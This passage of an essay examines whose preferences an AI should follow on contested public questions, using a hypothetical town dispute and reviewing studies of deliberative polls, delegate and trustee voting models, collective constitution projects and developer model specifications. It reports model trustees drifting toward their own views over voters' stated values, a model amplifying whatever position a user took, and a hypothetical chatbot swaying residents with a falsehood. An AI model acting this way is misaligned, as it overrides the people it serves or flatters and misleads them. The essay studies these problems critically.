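Hewitt and colleagues go further than the evidence when they take their main result to suggest that the models' influence is broadly desirable for people's understanding. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same researchers (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) say this interpretation assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information and reflection. They also grant that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons. In the town, a briefing about the vans would reduce support for the closure from 60 to 35. A chatbot that falsely told residents the closure would double their taxes might also reduce it to 35, and the comparison would not distinguish between the two.

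Two sets of changes can be correlated even when they go in opposite directions. Suppose deliberation raises support for three proposals by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a chatbot lowers support for them by 3, 2 and 1. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated.

The result may have another explanation, because the control group spent ten minutes talking about travel instead of thinking about taxes. Perhaps thinking about a tax proposal for that long tends to change people's minds in a certain direction, with or without a chatbot. Potter and colleagues had their control group write about politics, and a similar group here would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking.

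The models and the polls may also share a source of error. The people who write briefings and the developers who train models draw on much of the same published material, and the training data may include reports about the polls themselves. If that material is biased, agreement between the models and the polls is weaker evidence that either is right.

The comparison seems more useful as a warning sign. If a model consistently moved people away from the conclusions reached through deliberation, especially on questions that affect its developer's profits, somebody should find out why. Hewitt and colleagues recommend using the comparison in much this way, alongside tests of accuracy and fairness, and warn developers not to train models to score well on it. Such training would reward a model for moving people towards the recorded results by whatever means worked.

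Another approach is to ask the people whose minds have changed. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, who defended adaptive preferences in 2009, would separate good ones from bad by whether the person endorses them. By this test, an AI would count a preference if the person still endorsed it after learning how the AI had influenced her. This works well in many cases. A resident who turned against the closure because of the vans would keep her new view, and one who had heard the lie about taxes would drop hers. Ruth might say that she is content, or that she had forgotten how much she liked the market.

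But Bob, once converted, would endorse his conversion and say that the system had opened his eyes. Diana would say something similar about her trainer. The test works when an influence leaves a person's standards of judgement unchanged, but if it has changed those too, her endorsement is another preference that the AI helped to form.

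## What could replace majority approval?

Under the majority-approval rule, Bob's approval of his own conversion would count as much as anyone else's. Four proposals would change what the system counts. They differ in how they would treat the 25 residents who believe that vans will still deliver to a closed street:

| Proposal | What counts | What happens to the 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model judges people's interests | The model's estimate of how each option would affect each person | The model overrides their answers |
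| Equal approval across sides | Whether people on each side think an answer represents them fairly | They keep their view and judge whether the answer is fair to it |
| Public input with time to think | What people say after reading or discussing other people's views | They may correct themselves if somebody mentions the vans |
| Norms for the AI's role | Rules that the people affected could agree on | The model tells them about the ban, as a good librarian would |

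### Letting the model judge people's interests

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as the people they represent would vote, from trustees, who vote for whatever they think is best for those people. A model that follows the majority-approval rule is a kind of delegate. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who gave up his own judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

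In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both roles. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, each with a short biography. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on behalf of each voter on 30 proposals, with two roughly opposite proposals for each of 15 subjects. Ten of the subjects were contested, such as immigration and abortion. The other five were subjects on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water.

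As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, both in the short term and in the long term. One version of the experiment combined the scores as

$$U = (1-w)\,u_{\text{short}} + w\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the long term, and the model voted for the outcome with the higher $U$. (Another version used scores for six five-year periods.)

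One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored passing the proposal at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. If the long term has weight $w$, passing scores $55 + 15w$ in total and rejecting scores $75 - 25w$, so Claude votes for universal healthcare when $w$ is above 0.5.

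The vote can also change for reasons other than a longer view. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 and 90, and going without it at 50 and 40, so it votes yes whatever the value of $w$. The vote changed because the trustee's scores covered what would be good for Margaret and left out what she thinks is right, which is the sort of opinion Sagoff wanted to protect.

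Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own vote, with no voter in mind. On the contested subjects, all four models agreed with themselves more often as trustees focused on the long term than as delegates:

| Model | Agreement with its own view as delegate | As trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

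Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On subjects where experts agree, most of the models moved closer to the experts.

Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and biased ones. But the models' own views matched the experts' in 39 of 40 cases, so the trustees may simply have moved towards the model's view on both kinds of subject, which looks like expertise when the model is right and bias when nobody can say who is right. A developer could restrict trustees to settled subjects, but somebody would have to decide which subjects are settled, as the researchers did here.

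The shift also varied widely between groups. On contested subjects, the votes cast on behalf of Republicans agreed with the model's view 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The change was much bigger for voters earning less than $50,000 than for those earning more than $100,000.

The results on tariffs seem to contradict the main finding. All four models, like most economists, opposed higher tariffs when asked for their own view. The two Claude models voted against higher tariffs more often as trustees than as delegates (99% versus 63% for Sonnet, and 91% versus 57% for Haiku). But GPT-4o did so less often as a trustee (56% versus 60%), and GPT-4o mini far less often (3% versus 64%). As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs for 97 of the 100 voters, but it also voted yes for all 100 when the proposal was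 to keep tariffs low.

GPT-4o mini seems to have found benefits in whatever proposal it read, since it can't have judged both policies best for nearly everyone. On the contested subjects too, as a trustee, it moved towards its own view on all 11 proposals that it favoured and away from its own view on at least eight of the nine that it opposed. Much of its apparent drift is therefore a tendency to approve proposals. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to estimate utilities reliably. Claude Sonnet's drift is more convincing, because it moved towards its own view on 17 of the 20 contested proposals, including both "increase immigration" and "reduce immigration".

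These models are all old now, and a current one would probably be less easily swayed by wording. But the experiment would still have no human participants. Maria and Margaret don't exist, so nobody can find out whether their trustees served them well. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people whether they would endorse a trustee's votes once they understood what they were giving up.

In the town, a trustee that had read the plan would correct the mistake about the vans. It might even recognize that Ruth would enjoy her walks again, which no survey of her present wishes can reveal. It would have much less evidence to work from when a resident supports the closure because she thinks cars take an unfair share of the street. If one model served as trustee for everybody, its errors would all be in the same direction, unlike those of 100 independent residents.

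### Equal approval from each side

Stray's name for his proposal to choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides share is "maximum equal approval". If $A_g(x)$ is the share of side $g$ that thinks answer $x$ fairly includes its view, one way to write this is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \min_g A_g(x)$$

which picks the answer whose least satisfied side is as satisfied as possible.

For example, if the public is split 70–30, an answer that 90% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller side approve has 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% approval overall. Under Stray's rule, an answer that 65% of each side approves ranks higher.

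Stray's formula is easier to apply because it doesn't include the sizes of the two sides. A developer needs a good sample of each side but doesn't need to know whether the public is split 70–30 or 55–45. The rule would also probably be harder to satisfy with an empty phrase than a head count would. "The town should balance the needs of residents and drivers" might please 85 residents, but a driver wouldn't find her own reasons in it.

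People applying this rule report a judgement of fairness, not a preference about the street. The 25 might go on believing in the vans and still agree that an answer treats them fairly if it explains why people want a quiet street and then mentions the ban on vans. Or they might feel that it makes them look foolish, and withhold approval. The definition doesn't include accuracy, so a developer would have to require it separately. Stray compares his rule to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, and recommends the rule as a default when no more specific knowledge is available.

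Stray says that the same percentage of each side should approve. Taken literally, this would rank an answer with 50% approval from each side above one with 80% from one side and 78% from the other, even though more people on each side approve of the second. The formula above avoids this problem because it compares the answers by their lower approval rates, 50% and 78%.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a side. Suppose 2% of the town believes the closure is a plot to track residents' movements, and only 10% of this group will approve of an answer that doesn't take the plot seriously. If the developer counts the group as a side, an answer that satisfies 65% of supporters, 65% of opponents and 10% of this group loses to a muddled answer that satisfies 30% of each. Otherwise, the good answer wins. The rule can therefore give a veto to small groups that would have too little influence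 in a head count, and somebody has to decide which groups get one. A side can also pull answers in its direction by refusing to approve of anything moderate.

On vaccination, a trustee would follow the experts, which seems right for a question of fact. Equal approval would give people who reject vaccines as much influence over the answer as everyone else, unless the developer first decided that only one side is reasonable.

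Finally, the rule determines what to say about a dispute, not how to resolve it. The council would learn what each side thinks, presented in a way both accept, but would still have to decide whether to close the street.

### Asking the public more carefully

Developers have also tried giving the public a say in the principles that guide a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. In this experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own. The organisers favoured suggestions with support in every main opinion group. The software they used multiplies the groups' approval rates, so the two answers in the example above would score 0.9 × 0.2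 = 0.18 and 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42. The answer that both sides can accept wins, as it does under Stray's rule.

The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and a similar one on Anthropic's own. The two were about equally capable and had similar political leanings, but the first showed less social bias in tests. That model was only for research. Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

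Participants in that experiment read other people's suggestions but didn't discuss them. Their votes were probably more thoughtful than answers to an unexpected phone poll, but less thoughtful than answers to a deliberative poll.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted agreement on pairs of replies, in which case random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. Disagreement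 was most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that its ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so the model may have ranked the replies as people would because of that training rather than because of the Spec. The company also chose the prompts, and every participant could read English.

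Participants could also write their own criteria for a good reply and rate them. According to OpenAI, a rating's sign showed whether the model should do something or avoid it, and its size, from 0 to 10, showed how much the participant cared. Unlike a simple ranking, these ratings indicate how strong a preference is. But one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's, and only the person who wrote a criterion rated it.

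OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the rankings into proposed changes. The researcher sometimes noticed more than the system did. In one conversation, for example, only the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicide. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. OpenAI was also less willing to change its most basic rules than its defaults. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

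As a result, OpenAI changed the wording of the Spec. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't report training a model on the new wording to see whether it behaved differently, a test that Collective Constitutional AI did include.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) proposes asking people about values rather than policies or replies. The method produces a "moral graph". Each participant describes what they think matters in a particular situation, and a "values card" summarises their answer. Other participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation, and each judgement becomes an arrow on the graph pointing to the wiser card.

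Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether to support the closure. One card says to consider what would be convenient for your household. Another says to find out who would have trouble adapting. Ninety participants start with the first card and ten with the second. But after seeing both, 70 of the 100 say that someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser. A count of starting cards favours the first by 90 to 10, but the graph favours the second.

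This lets uninformed people defer to those who know more, without anyone naming the experts in advance. It also resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, except that real people, rather than a superintelligence, judge which changes are improvements. People still judge wisdom by voting, however, and a community can be wrong about who is wise. A town full of people like the converted Bob would draw an arrow from ordinary scepticism to conspiracy theories. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on several hundred Americans and produced a graph, but didn't retrain a model on it.

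AI could also help people think before anyone asks for their views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants first read about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and not to supply conclusions. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy by text.

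Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, as measured by an index that scores things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the median group in the video condition. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone had no detectable effect on discussion quality, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

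The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to people who picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 108 messages against human ratings and compared the scores with another model's. These checks make the bias less likely but don't rule it out.

Better discussion didn't change people's opinions more. On a seven-point scale, the average person moved by 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video, and the direction was the same in all three conditions. The chatbot only made the change happen earlier. About 30% of chatbot users changed their rating before the group discussion, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, who presumably changed theirs for no particular reason. This is reassuring about manipulation, because the chatbot didn't seem to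 push people anywhere that discussion wouldn't have taken them. But a developer who surveyed participants afterwards would have learned much the same from all three conditions. Li and colleagues studied how people discuss policies and did not use the results to train a model.

All these projects improve on simply asking people whether they approve. Their common weakness is that the organiser chooses the prompts or topics and decides what to do with the results. Only Collective Constitutional AI trained a model directly on what the public had said, and it did so once.

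### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow the standards that suit their social role, as we expect a doctor or a librarian to follow the standards of the job. This would replace the search for the right preferences to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning from preferences works for narrow tasks. Someone planning a trip usually knows how much comfort she would give up to save an hour, so a system can learn a single score for each option. But if a general assistant helps her for years, her preferences will change. If they change because she has learned something, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she were informed. But people's preferences also change because they drift, adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases the later preferences are no more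 informed than the earlier ones. Her preferences then don't determine what the assistant should do, so it needs some other standard, such as an ideal of what a good assistant would do for someone whose values are changing.

This helps with the cases of Bob and Diana, which had exactly the same numbers. A good news service doesn't convert people to conspiracy theories to make them easier to please, even if Bob would approve afterward. A good personal trainer does nudge a tired client, because that is much of a trainer's job. The two roles have different norms, which explain a difference between the cases that no sum of preferences could.

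Similarly, a resident who asks the town librarian about the closure expects her to find the plan, mention that it bans vans, and explain why people disagree, rather than say what most people think. The librarian corrects the mistake the 25 made because accuracy is part of her job, and she doesn't need a theory of informed preferences to do it. She also doesn't have to add up anyone's gains and losses, since the council makes the decision. Residents who disagree about the street could well agree that a librarian should behave this way.

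Developers already publish norms of this kind. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. So neither the majority's view nor the user's is supposed to determine the answer to a contested question.

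The new Spec also takes a position on delegates and trustees. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can say so and help her think it through, but it must not treat its guess about what she would decide as a decision she has made. This is close to Harsanyi's preference autonomy, because the model may give her the information she needs to form an informed preference but must leave her to form it herself.

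Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues before this revision, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was among the models that amplified whatever position a user took.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules and more on character. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on all sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer its own opinion on divisive political issues. It may decline to give one even when asked, which is more reticent than OpenAI's rule. Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people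 disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if many people won't like it.

That limit separates the main street's two disputes well, since whether vans may enter is a question of fact and whether quiet matters more than convenience is a question of values. Other cases are harder to classify. Fulay and colleagues treated the minimum wage as contested and free trade as settled, but many voters would disagree.

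### Who chooses the norms?

A preference utilitarian can reply that somebody's preferences must still determine which norms the AI follows. If the town wants an impartial librarian, that is because its residents prefer one, and other towns might prefer a librarian who campaigns. The proposal therefore seems to shift the problem of whose preferences count to the choice of norms, without solving it.

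Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should settle disputed norms. Their answer draws on contractualism, a family of moral theories on which the right rules are those that everyone affected could reasonably agree to. Some contractualists test a rule by the strongest complaint any one person has against it, regardless of how many others share that complaint, which can give a different result from adding up preferences.

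Suppose that the town's chatbot could follow one of two norms. If it states the majority's view, each of the 60 supporters gains 2 because their side becomes more influential, and each of the 40 opponents loses 2. If it explains both sides and corrects mistakes, everyone gains 0.3. The totals are

$$60 \times 2 - 40 \times 2 = 40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 \times 0.3 = 30$$

so a utilitarian sum favours stating the majority's view. An opponent's complaint against that norm is the 2.3 that she would be better off under the other one. A supporter's complaint against the impartial norm is only 1.7. A contractualist who compares the strongest complaints therefore chooses the impartial norm, and would choose it even if there were a million supporters.

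The calculation still depends on preferences, though. It uses the same numbers as the utilitarian sum, and comparing two people's complaints is as difficult as comparing their utilities. It also requires a list of the people affected, so someone still has to decide whether commuters belong on it. An approach based on actual agreement avoids comparing complaints, but anyone who does well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

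The reply is right that preferences play a part in choosing norms, but it doesn't follow that an AI should add up preferences whenever it answers a question. If a town votes to have an impartial librarian, she doesn't need to hold another vote before she tells somebody that the plan bans vans. A utilitarian may even agree, reasoning that people will get more of what they want over the years if they can trust the library. Developers also choose norms rarely enough that they could use proper samples and allow time for discussion, which would be impossible for millions of separate answers.

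AI companies currently write the norms themselves instead of deriving them by summation or agreement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. The company has asked the public where it disagrees with the new version, but it decides what to do with the replies. Anthropic likewise writes its own constitution. Most people might accept both companies' norms on contested questions, and the 80% agreement in OpenAI's survey is some evidence of that. But if a company adopted a norm because 80% of people approved of it, it would be using majority approval to choose the rules instead of the answers. The 40 opponents in the town would be safer only as long as the majority kept approving of a rule that gives them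 a fair hearing.
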